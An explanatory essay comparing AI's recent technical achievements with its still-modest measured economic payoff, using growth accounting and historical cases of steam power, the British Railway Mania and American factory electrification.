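# Is AI's economic value catching up with its technical value? Evidence from earlier general-purpose technologies

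## What technical value and economic value mean

The technical value of a technology is what it can demonstrably do, whether or not anyone pays for it. Its economic value is the benefit to users, revenue to sellers, returns to investors or higher national output that its use produces. Economic value often comes much later. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all worked for decades before they added much to national output. Artificial intelligence (AI) has raised the question of delay again, because its abilities have grown very quickly while economists still disagree about whether its effects appear in productivity figures.

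The gap is easiest to see in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers from 1859. Alpöge worked with Anthropic's internal Claude models (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Six weeks earlier, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had published 372 results on open problems in a single day.

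None of this has earned much money so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) ranked the day of OpenAI's release among the biggest in the history of mathematics, but knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. One result speeds up the Fourier transform, which is central to signal processing, but so slightly that Aaronson does not expect anyone to deploy it soon. Aaronson does expect some of the ideas to prove useful in practice once mathematicians have understood them. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the price of computing at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. The computing behind all 372 results would therefore sell for a few hundred thousand dollars at most, excluding the failed attempts on some 3,600 other problems.

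The evidence is less clear for the whole economy. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, judges AI's effect on national productivity growth to be small so far. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI (models that produce text, code or images) arrived. Both can be right, since one sector may be too small to change the national figure much. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, writes of AI that "nobody knows how it will affect the economy."

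### What makes a technology general-purpose

Most comparisons between AI and older machines use the idea of a general-purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992), a working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995, set out the three standard criteria.

The first is pervasiveness, meaning that many industries can use the technology because it performs a very generic function. The steam engine and later the electric motor provided continuous rotary motion, and electronics provides binary logic. It is rarely obvious beforehand how widely such a function can be used. Sewing and polishing did not look like jobs for a rotating shaft, and few people would have described mixing fuel and air in a car engine as computing.

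The second is room for improvement, so that the function keeps getting cheaper or better and new users find it worth adopting. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call the third "innovational complementarities". When the core technology advances, the industries that use it get more out of their research and development, and their inventions make further advances in the core technology more profitable.

That third criterion can lead firms to invest too little in research. Suppose a chip maker could halve the price of its chips, which would let a hospital supplier build a new kind of scanner. Part of the gain from cheaper chips would go to the hospital supplier, and part of the gain from the scanner would go to the chip maker as extra sales. Because neither firm collects the full benefit of its own research, each spends less on it than would be best for the two together. Each also has to guess what the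 other will invent. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that arm's-length markets will produce innovation that is "too little, too late" on both sides. Their theory therefore predicts a slow payoff even if no firm makes a mistake. However, they modelled a core technology and its users, not a whole economy, so applying their result to national growth is an informal step.

Looser definitions are common and can be circular. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes a general-purpose technology as one that has many uses and increases productivity throughout the economy. By that definition, AI wouldn't qualify until the productivity gains had arrived, so the label couldn't help predict them. The 1992 criteria are more useful here because an observer can check them early.

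### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

How long a productivity boost lasts depends on the kind of invention behind it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds and uses a familiar object to represent each.

The light bulb let people see their work better and have fewer accidents. Output per hour rose as workplaces installed it, and once they all had it, the rise stopped. If the bulb made workers 2% more productive and took ten years to spread, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to growth in each of those years and nothing afterwards, but output per hour would stay 2% higher.

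The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, is the general-purpose case because it set off a chain of further inventions. Factories could first replace their belts and shafts with motors, and then rearrange the floor because machines no longer had to stand near the engine. Each step had its own light-bulb effect, and because the steps overlapped, growth stayed high for longer. The microscope represents a different kind of invention, one that raises growth by making research itself more efficient. It makes later discoveries easier, in fields its inventor may never have thought about.

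Baily and colleagues think generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of their work, gives evidence for each criterion. On adoption, they cite a Gallup poll from late 2025 in which half of US workers said they had used AI at work, though only 13% used it daily. For knock-on invention, they cite coding agents and tools that connect models to robots. The core technology was also improving fast, with the cost of training a model of a given size halving about every eight months through 2024. Researchers were already using AI to repair imperfect images, search for drugs and draft papers.

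This evidence describes the character of the technology more than its results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment at their own firm over the previous three years.

The most serious doubt Baily and colleagues raise is about the baseline. Earlier information technology, including the machine learning that ran search engines and online shops before ChatGPT, already contributes to the recent growth trend, and that contribution may be fading. If so, generative AI would have to replace it just to keep growth at its current rate. They also wonder whether models can discover anything fundamental, which matters a good deal for the comparison with the microscope. The proofs of autumn 2026, which came after their paper,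 largely settle that doubt for mathematics. Other sciences may be slower, since a computer can check a proof but a new drug still needs years of trials in patients.

### Four payoffs that can come apart

Even a dynamo need not make anyone rich. "Economic value" covers four different payoffs, and an invented product shows how loosely they hang together.

Suppose investors spend $500 million developing an AI program that prepares tax returns. In a small country, one million households use it each year, and each would pay up to $300 rather than go without it.

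If the company gives the product away, users gain $300 million a year, but the company has no revenue and its investors have lost their money or soon will. Measured national productivity does not change either, because households used to do their taxes themselves, and official statistics do not count that unpaid time.

If the company now charges $280, revenue is $280 million and users keep only $20 each, or $20 million in all. Economists call this consumer surplus, the difference between what users would pay and what they do pay. The investors' return depends on costs. If running the program takes $20 of computing per household, $260 million is left over each year, a 52% return on the original $500 million. If it takes $275, the same revenue leaves $5 million, a 1% return. Returns also depend on when an investor buys in. Someone who pays $5.2 billion for the company once it makes $260 million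 a year earns 5% a year on the same business that earns its original investors 52%.

Finally, suppose accountants buy the program instead, and competition has pushed the price down to $25 a return. The program saves five hours on each of a million returns, which is 0.5% of all paid hours if the country works a billion a year. If the accountants fill that time with other work of equal value, national output rises by about 0.5% with no extra hours, an enormous gain for a single product. The seller takes in $25 million, but running costs are $20 a return, so its investors again earn 1%.

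### How much innovators keep

The tax company's share of the value ranged from none to nearly all, depending on price and competition. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that between 1948 and 2001, real innovators in US business kept an average of about 2.2% of the total value their innovations created for society.

The method treats an innovation as a fall in the cost of making something. At first the innovator can hold its price above the new cost and keep part of the saving as profit beyond the normal return on capital. Then rivals copy the idea, patents lapse, and the price falls towards cost, so buyers get the saving instead. The innovator's overall share depends on how much of the saving it keeps at the start and how fast that portion shrinks. Nordhaus estimated from data on profits and productivity that the initial portion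 is about 7% and that it shrinks by about 20% a year.

Suppose an innovation saves $100 a year forever. The innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than a dollar by the eleventh, while society gains $100 every year. Future money is worth less than present money, so both streams need discounting. At a discount rate of 9% a year, the innovator's stream is worth about $26 today and society's about $1,210, so the innovator's share is 2.2%. At 5%, the share drops to 1.4% because the distant years, in which the innovator earns almost nothing, count for more.

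Nordhaus's estimate is an average over half a century and all kinds of innovation, including many that nobody could have patented. A company that dominates its market may keep far more of the value it creates. The estimate also covers only extra profit, which is much smaller than revenue, so dividing AI companies' sales by 0.022 would not give the social value of AI. Revenue is still a poor measure of total value, because it includes money that only covers the seller's costs and leaves out consumer surplus, which is most of the benefit on Nordhaus's figures.

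### Measuring national productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when people work with better methods, and it also rises when they simply have more equipment. Total factor productivity compares output with labour and capital combined, so more equipment alone does not raise it. Growth accounting is the sum that separates the two:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in hours)

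The shares are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. Using them as weights assumes that markets pay each input roughly what it adds to output.

Suppose output grows 3% in a year, hours worked grow 1%, capital grows 4%, and capital's share of income is 35%. Labour productivity grows by about 3 − 1 = 2%. Extra capital accounts for 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 points of output growth, and extra hours account for 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 points. The remaining 3 − 1.4 − 0.65 = 0.95 points are growth in total factor productivity. The other 1.05 points of labour productivity growth come from an increase in capital per hour worked.

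If a rush to build data centres lifts capital growth to 6% while output and hours grow as before, labour productivity still grows 2%, but growth in total factor productivity falls to 0.25%. Some of the disagreement over AI reflects this difference between the two measures. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes two economists. Jason Furman of Harvard credits AI with perhaps half a percentage point of US productivity growth in total since 2019. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD replies, in effect, that the labour productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, and sees no AI miracle. If AI has raised labour productivity mainly through heavier investment, the two disagree less than they seem to.

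Total factor productivity is the part of output that measured inputs do not explain, so it reflects much besides new machines. Krugman points out that the great productivity boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technologies. Total factor productivity is also mismeasured when firms spend heavily on training and reorganisation that statisticians do not record as investment, which is the idea behind the productivity J-curve. Forecasting it is hard too. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that use the same formula for AI's effect on total factor productivity but reach very different answers because their assumptions differ.

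### When the clock starts

Any claim that a technology's economic value came late needs a starting date, which could reasonably be the invention, the first sale or the start of wide use. For computers, Baily and colleagues start with the invention. The transistor and the basics of system design existed by the end of the 1940s, about fifty years before the surge in productivity. The delay is several years shorter if counted from the first commercial computers in the early 1950s, and ten or fifteen years if counted from the spread of personal computers through offices in the 1980s.

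How long AI's delay looks also depends on the starting date. ELIZA, a chatbot that played a psychotherapist, dates from the 1960s. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, appeared in 2017, OpenAI began selling access to a large language model in 2020, and ChatGPT brought in the general public in late 2022. Counted from these dates, the delay as of December 2026 is about sixty, nine, six or four years. People who compare computing's fifty years with ChatGPT's four, and conclude that AI has decades left, are counting computing from its invention and AI from its wide use. Counted from wide use, the computer's delay was ten or fifteen years, and AI's has lasted four so far.

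## Steam engines and railways, 1770–1880

Steam power took even longer than computing to raise national output. James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830, and its effect peaked between 1850 and 1870. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts made these estimates in a working paper, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), by applying growth accounting to British records from 1760 to 1910. The working paper puts the lag after Watt's patent at about 80 years, roughly the start of the peak, and the published version (Crafts, 2004) puts it at about a hundred, roughly the end.

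### Why Watt's engine was not enough

Thomas Newcomen's steam engines, the first to be widely used, heated and cooled the same cylinder on every stroke, which wasted a lot of fuel. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot. His engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that took a Newcomen engine 30.

Watt's engines still ran on low-pressure steam. High pressure gets more work out of the same coal, but it needs much stronger boilers. Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century in Cornwall, where tin mines paid so much for coal that the savings justified the stronger boilers. The engines were uneconomical for textile mills until the Lancashire boiler arrived in the early 1840s. Around 1850, advances in the theory of heat explained why high pressure saved fuel, and engineers then pursued higher pressures much harder. The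 same work then took 5 pounds of coal, and by the early twentieth century it took 2.

Mill owners judged steam by its yearly cost per horsepower, including fuel, labour and the engine itself. Crafts puts this at £20.40 for a Lancashire mill in both 1800 and 1830, falling to £13.40 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Because steam was no cheaper in 1830 than in 1800, many owners sensibly stayed with water wheels. Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, when each provided 160,000 horsepower. By 1870 steam supplied about two million.

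### A small share of a large economy

Growth accounting weights the growth of each input by its share of national income, which shows why steam's slow spread had so little national effect. Between 1760 and 1800, steam horsepower per worker grew 4.3% a year, which is fast, but steam engines earned their owners only 0.1% of national income. Steam therefore added only about 0.004 percentage points a year (4.3% × 0.001) to labour productivity growth. Even if horsepower per worker had grown ten times as fast, it would have added less than 0.05 points at that income share.

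Cheaper power gave a second, similar-sized gain. The table adds the two together for stationary engines, and sets them beside the contribution of railways.

| Period | Growth in steam horsepower per worker (% a year) | Engines' share of national income (%) | Added by stationary engines (points a year) | Added by railways (points a year) | Total from steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
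| 1800–30 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Horsepower per worker grew at much the same pace throughout, but the share of the economy that steam affected rose more than twentyfold. In total, steam raised British output per worker by about 1% in the seventy years before 1830 and by about 20% in the eighty years after.

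These figures leave out knock-on gains, such as new kinds of factory that only steam made possible. The omission probably matters little for the early period, because the major textile machines of the industrial revolution were first built for other forms of power and steam was slow to spread beyond a few trades. In 1870, mining and cotton still used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

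The omission matters more after 1850. Kishtainy points out that steam delivered its full economic benefit only once employers had moved workers into factories, which took time. Better engines also helped, such as the Corliss, which reached Britain in 1861. It saved fuel and delivered smoother power, and some economists credit it with making larger factories and denser industrial towns worthwhile. Crafts expects that measuring these gains, if it were possible, would place even more of steam's economic benefit in the second half of the century.

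Transport also had to change. The costs above are for a mill in a district with cheap coal, which many places lacked. In the United States, steam became the cheaper source of power for manufacturers in most locations only in the 1850s.

Railways, which began as a use of the steam engine, affected productivity much sooner than stationary engines did. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and over the next twenty years railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Of that, 0.14 points came from the enormous amount of capital investors put in, and only 0.02 points came from efficiency gains on the railways. Between 1850 and 1870, those efficiency gains added 0.14 points a year. By then, many investors in the lines had lost a lot of money.

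### The Railway Mania

Britain had already been through one railway boom in the mid-1830s. Shares collapsed in 1837 and a long depression followed, but the companies finished their lines and began to pay good dividends. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the boom as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. The public concluded from it that sceptics about railways had been wrong.

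The second boom, known as the Railway Mania, began in late 1843 with good harvests, low interest rates and rising railway dividends. Each new line needed an Act of Parliament so that the company could force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). The country had only about 2,000 miles in service when the boom began.

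*The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko 2012) compares railway promoters' forecasts with the results. Promoters typically forecast that a new line would cost £20,000 a mile to build and take in £2,000 a mile each year. If running costs took 40% of revenue, as people expected, that would leave £1,200 a mile, a return of 6%. Many investors seem to have hoped for revenue of £3,000 a mile, which would have meant a return of 9%.

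All three assumptions were too optimistic. Construction cost at least 50% more than forecast, revenue was 30 to 40% lower, and running costs took about half of revenue. A line that cost £30,000 a mile to build and took in £1,300 a mile each year would have £650 left after running costs, a return of about 2.2%. British government debt paid around 3% at the time, with no risk of construction overruns.

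The East Anglian Railway's promoters told Parliament that it would cost £8,786 a mile to build and bring in £1,070 a mile each year. It cost £18,342 a mile, and in 1855, after several years of normal service, it brought in £687 a mile. That revenue was less than 4% of the construction cost, before operating costs.

Few people saw this coming. Odlyzko finds that the question of whether there would be enough passengers and freight had been prominent in the 1830s but almost disappeared from public debate by 1845. Critics such as *The Times* asked instead where all the money would come from. In October 1846 the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a widely read survey of the industry. Odlyzko argues that readers could have worked out from it that railways as a whole could not earn the returns investors expected. Companies spent another £100 million over the next three years.

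Honest, well-run companies saw their profits plummet along with the fraudulent ones, because both had built or bought new lines that cost too much and carried too little traffic. Popular accounts often blame fraud, and George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, had falsified accounts and taken money from shareholders. Odlyzko concludes that false accounts hid the poor returns for a while but did not cause them.

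### Shares on a 10% deposit

Buyers of railway shares put down a deposit, usually about 10%, and agreed to pay the rest in instalments, known as calls, as construction went on. This made it easy to commit to far more railway than anyone had yet paid for.

For example, an investor might pay a £2 deposit on a £20 railway share and owe the remaining £18. If the value of a fully paid share rises 10% to £22, the part-paid share is worth £4, double the deposit. If the value instead falls 10% to £18, the part-paid share is worth nothing, and the investor still owes £18.

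Campbell (2010), in *Bubbles and Leverage*, collected daily prices for every railway share on the London Stock Exchange from 1843 to 1850. People who subscribed to new railways in 1845 and sold on the first day of trading made 107% on average, after adjusting for market movements. If they had had to pay in full at the start, they would have made between 3% and 7%. By the end of 1845, 186 new railway companies were on the exchange with share capital of £158 million. Investors had paid in £15.6 million of this, enough to fully finance about 18 of the companies. The unpaid £142 million equalled about a quarter of Britain's national output that year.

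When the railways then called for instalments on their shares, some shareholders sold one railway's shares to pay the instalment on another's, and others sold to avoid paying. Campbell studied 971 calls and found that, in the week of a call, a share fell 9.7% relative to other railway shares. About half of that drop had reversed within five weeks, which suggests that many shareholders sold because they needed cash.

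Spending on railway construction peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did. Odlyzko puts railway investment that year at £44 million, or 7.3% of national output and half of all investment in Britain. Campbell uses an older estimate of 6.7% of output. By either estimate, it was about twice military spending, and nearly all of it came from private individuals.

### What shareholders earned

The best-known index of railway shares fell from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849, a drop of 64%. Charlotte Brontë owned shares in one of Hudson's companies. The shares had originally cost £50 and had once traded at £120, but at the end of 1849 they stood at £20, and she doubted that there would be a dividend.

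Shareholders in railways that were already running before the boom did better than those who backed new ones. Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’*, calculates that someone who held the established railways from January 1843 to the end of 1850 earned about 6% in total, including dividends, compared with about 51% for other large companies. Campbell's index implies a loss of 44%, after dividends, for someone who bought the established railways at the peak in August 1845. Their average dividends rose from 4.3% of paid-up capital in 1843 to 7.2% in 1847, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850.

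Losses on railway investments fell mainly on ordinary shareholders. Lenders and holders of preference shares, which had first claim on dividends, almost always did well, as did shareholders of companies that bigger railways bought or leased at generous prices.

### Were the prices irrational?

Odlyzko calls the Mania a collective hallucination. Campbell disagrees, having compared established railways with other large companies in each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, allowing for size and risk. Judged by their current dividends, railways looked too expensive for 31 to 110 weeks, depending on the method. But dividends were rising, and investors could reasonably pay for growth they foresaw. Once Campbell allowed for dividend changes over the following two years, the overpricing disappeared. When the calculation covered five years of later dividends, a little of it reappeared.

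In *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, Campbell (2012) describes railway investors as rational but short-sighted. They forecast the next couple of years quite well but had little idea what would happen after that. The prices of new railways, which had not yet paid dividends, are consistent with this account. At the market's peak, those prices made sense if the railways would eventually pay about 5.3% a year. That was less than the 7.2% that established lines later paid at their best, and less than the 7.9% that new companies' prospectuses promised on average.

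Most buyers of railway shares were not naive investors. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, examined Parliament's lists of subscribers to new railway lines. Women and clergymen, whom Victorian satire often portrayed as the victims, provided 1.2% of the capital. Merchants provided 31%, and the top 4% of subscribers provided half of all the money. The lists record only the first buyers, some of whom probably sold to less experienced people, so they are better evidence of who launched the boom than of who held the shares when prices fell.

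An earlier paper, *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’* (Campbell and Turner, 2010), considered whether railway share prices could have fallen without investors having made a mistake. While a new technology is a small part of the economy, investors can spread its risk across other holdings. Once the whole economy is likely to adopt it, they no longer can, so they demand higher returns and share prices fall. Campbell and Turner found little evidence that this happened with railways.

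Campbell's test shows that investors priced railways consistently with other shares, given what they expected. It doesn't test whether those expectations were reasonable. Odlyzko argues that they weren't, and seems to have the better case on that point. Campbell argues that the damage from so many new lines was hard to predict, but Parliament had approved those lines in public, and anyone could have added up the mileage. Still, a recession, a famine and a banking crisis also hit Britain between 1845 and 1847, and few investors could have planned for all of them.

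### The American version, built on debt

The United States expanded its railroad network from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. At the peak, railroad construction accounted for nearly 5% of national output, a smaller share than in Britain in 1847. The main difference from Britain was that American railroads raised more than three-quarters of the money by issuing bonds, because American stock markets were small (Ahamed, 2026). Ahamed's commentary, *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, warns that the boom in AI investment could end as the railroad boom did.

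A company with disappointing revenue can cut its dividend and keep operating, as British railways did in 1849, but it goes bankrupt if it can't pay the interest on its bonds. Many American lines ran through thinly populated country or duplicated one another, and by the autumn of 1872 barely 100 of the 350 railroad companies were paying dividends.

Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a railroad from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. By early 1873 he had raised $14 million. War between France and Prussia had made European investors less willing to buy American bonds, and political scandals had put them off railroads in particular. Cooke began lending the railroad money from his own bank, which depositors could withdraw at any time, even though the unfinished line could not repay it for years.

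On 18 September 1873 New York's largest banks refused to lend Cooke's bank any more, and it closed. The stock exchange shut for ten days. Within two years American railroads had stopped paying interest on a third of their bonds and had stopped building new lines. The Panic of 1873 delayed the network's growth by about five years. Construction then revived, with further booms and busts in the 1880s and 1890s.

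### What the railways were worth to everyone else

Railways carried people and freight whether or not their shareholders made money. Between 1847 and 1850, the worst years for British investors, receipts at the ten largest railways rose 44%, but dividends fell because mileage rose 110%. On Crafts's figures, railways raised British output per worker by about 8% between 1830 and 1870. Investors returned in the 1860s for a third boom, which added about as much track as the Mania had, although this time much of the money came through complicated financial arrangements (Odlyzko, 2022, *The railway mania of the 1860s*).

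In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the most famous attempt to measure what railways were worth to a whole economy, Robert Fogel estimated how much more it would have cost to move the same goods without them. He called this difference the "social saving". For example, if railroads carried 100 million tons of freight a year at $2 a ton, and shipping it by boat and wagon would have cost $5 a ton, the social saving would be $300 million a year. For the United States in 1890, Fogel put the saving on freight at less than 5% of national output. Boats were cheap and America had a lot of navigable water, so the railroad's advantage on many long journeys was smaller than people had assumed.

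This shocked historians who had thought railroads indispensable. But saving even a few per cent of national output every year is a large gain for one technology, and most of the savings went to shippers and their customers.

The estimate could be too high or too low. It assumes that people would have shipped the same goods over the same distances at the higher price. They would actually have shipped less or produced things closer to home, so the true saving would be smaller. Fogel also had to guess what canals would have charged if they had carried the railroads' traffic as well as their own. If crowding had pushed up their rates, the saving would be larger. The freight figure also leaves out passengers and the value of their time.

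The hardest objection to settle is that cheap transport changes where people live and what they make, and a calculation that holds both fixed will miss this effect. In Britain the effect was probably small at first, because canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow into industrial cities. Fogel's method probably misses more in the United States, where much of the interior filled up only as the railroads arrived.

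## The electrification of factories, 1880–1930

Electric motors took nearly forty years to raise American factory productivity noticeably, about half as long as steam took in Britain. Thomas Edison began selling electricity from a central power station in New York in 1882, and a factory probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. In 1899 motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. Their share rose to 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929 (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

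*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) compares the spread of electric motors with total factor productivity in American manufacturing. Productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Electric motors had therefore gone from supplying almost no factory power to supplying half of it before productivity growth picked up.

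The table applies growth accounting to indexes by the economist John Kendrick, which Devine reprints, and assumes that 30% of income went to capital.

| Average growth, % a year | 1899–1919 | 1919–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Hours worked | 2.8 | −0.5 |
| Capital | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| Total factor productivity | about 0.3 | about 5.2 |

Factory output grew only a little faster in the 1920s than before, but factories needed almost no extra workers or equipment to achieve that growth. In 1929 they made 64% more than in 1919 with 8% more capital and 5% fewer hours. David and Wright find the same jump in annual figures for labour productivity, which is a useful check because 1919, just after the war, could be a misleading starting year. Trend growth in labour productivity rose from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–1929. Kendrick's figures may be somewhat high. Bakker, Crafts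 and Woltjer (2019), in *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy*, re-estimated productivity for 38 American industries and found slower productivity growth across the economy than Kendrick had.

The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in 1990, when he used it to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the argument, suggests that people in 1900 might have said dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". David argues that factories gained little from electricity until they had reorganised around it.

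### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine usually drove every machine. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The shafts and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and keeping them moving took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a line shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

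The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms with power from a dam upriver. The mill could now easily use distant water power, but its belts and layout stayed the same.

In the 1890s some factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft. Engineers called this group drive. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting in roughly 40 workshops. Managers could stop one group while the others ran, and could put workshops where belts from a central engine would hardly have reached. In 1897, for example, the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings, each at right angles to the main building.

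Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. Because fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, this saved less than 1% of the total. An owner who thought of electricity as a cheaper substitute for steam power had little reason to switch quickly.

The larger gains came from unit drive, which put a motor on each machine and eliminated the shafts. Factories could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through without doubling back. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. The roof no longer had to support heavy shafting, which made lighter, single-storey buildings practical. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building.

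Manufacturers told an engineering meeting in 1901 that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Most people who reported such results were enthusiasts, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

Unit drive also needed far more motor capacity than group drive. Ten lathes that each draw up to 5 horsepower, but rarely all at once, might share one 10-horsepower motor under group drive. With unit drive, each lathe needs its own 5-horsepower motor, for a total of 50 horsepower. According to Devine, unit drive usually required five to seven times as much capacity. Machines also had to be adapted for individual motors, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had done this for only 30% of their products. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many jobs.

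Nobody counted how many factories used each system. Devine infers from trade journals, textbooks and the design of machine tools that unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War. The inference is reasonable, but without counts, the main evidence linking unit drive to the productivity surge of the 1920s is that the two happened at about the same time.

### Why owners kept their old factories

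An old factory can be worth keeping even when a new one would cost less to run. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $100,000 a year to run. An electric factory with the same output would cost $85,000 a year to run and $250,000 to build. If interest and wear come to 10% of the building cost each year, the new factory's full cost is $110,000 a year. The owner does better to keep the old one, because the money spent building it can't be recovered.

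When the old factory wears out, the owner has to build a new one. If a new steam factory would cost $200,000 to build, its full cost is $120,000 a year. The electric factory is now $10,000 a year cheaper, even though the technology hasn't changed.

David and Wright think this was a large part of why adoption was slow before the 1920s. Owners of serviceable plants often just added motors to the equipment they had, which gave them group drive at best. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms put up many new buildings, which they could design around unit drive.

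Until utilities expanded, a factory that needed much electricity usually had to generate it. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied it for 57%. Steam turbines had made electricity from large power stations much cheaper, and alternating current could carry it long distances. Utility rates, adjusted for inflation, fell substantially after 1914–17. Some utilities also provided technical help. From 1905, for example, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them at no charge. Small firms that had rented space and shaft power in someone else's building could now afford their own premises.

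### What else changed in the 1920s

If electricity caused the surge, productivity should have accelerated in nearly every industry, since nearly every industry used motors. David and Wright found that it did in 13 of 14 industry groups between 1909–19 and 1919–29. The exception was transportation equipment, which includes cars and had already grown unusually fast in the 1910s.

Their second piece of evidence is that factories began to use less capital for each unit of output. Between 1899 and 1909, the ratio of capital to output rose in all 17 industry groups they examined, but in the 1920s it fell in 15 of them. The industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital, and this correlation grew stronger during the decade. Unit drive could explain the pattern, because it saved on shafting and heavy buildings and kept machines busy for more of the day.

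But David and Wright also credit changes in the labour market. More than a million immigrants a year, mostly European, had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this immigration, and new laws in the early 1920s largely ended it. After 1920, the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to other prices, was 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively, kept workers longer and had a strong reason to use each hour of labour well. High schools were also turning out many more people who could read instructions and learn new routines.

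Output per worker and output per unit of capital rose together across industries, which suggests that factories had become better organised. If firms had simply replaced expensive workers with machines, output per worker would have risen while output per unit of capital fell. Unit drive made much of the reorganisation possible, but Henry Ford's moving assembly line was spreading at the same time, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Growth-accounting estimates attribute between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity in the 1920s to electrification.

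### Did other countries get the same boost?

*Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compares electricity use per factory worker in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan. Electricity use followed a similar path in the three European countries, at about a third of the American level for most of the period, but their productivity growth differed. British growth accelerated between the wars, while French growth sped up in the 1920s and stalled in the 1930s. German labour productivity grew 2.8% a year from 1925 to 1938, against 2.1% before 1913, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

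Ristuccia and Solomou looked at 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. The correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in labour productivity was only 0.22, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. They conclude that the theory of general-purpose technologies comes close to the truism that big technological changes have big effects.

This is a good argument against expecting every country that electrifies to get an American-style boom. It is a weaker argument against David and Wright, who had already compared the two countries and attributed much of America's larger gain to its managers and schools. The British test also covers only five years, during a slump and recovery. And it measures electricity use, whereas on David's account a factory could use plenty of electricity and gain little if it kept its old layout. Ristuccia and Solomou accept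 that American factories got a boost, and their earlier paper, *Electricity Diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, had linked faster growth to electricity in the United States, Britain and Japan.

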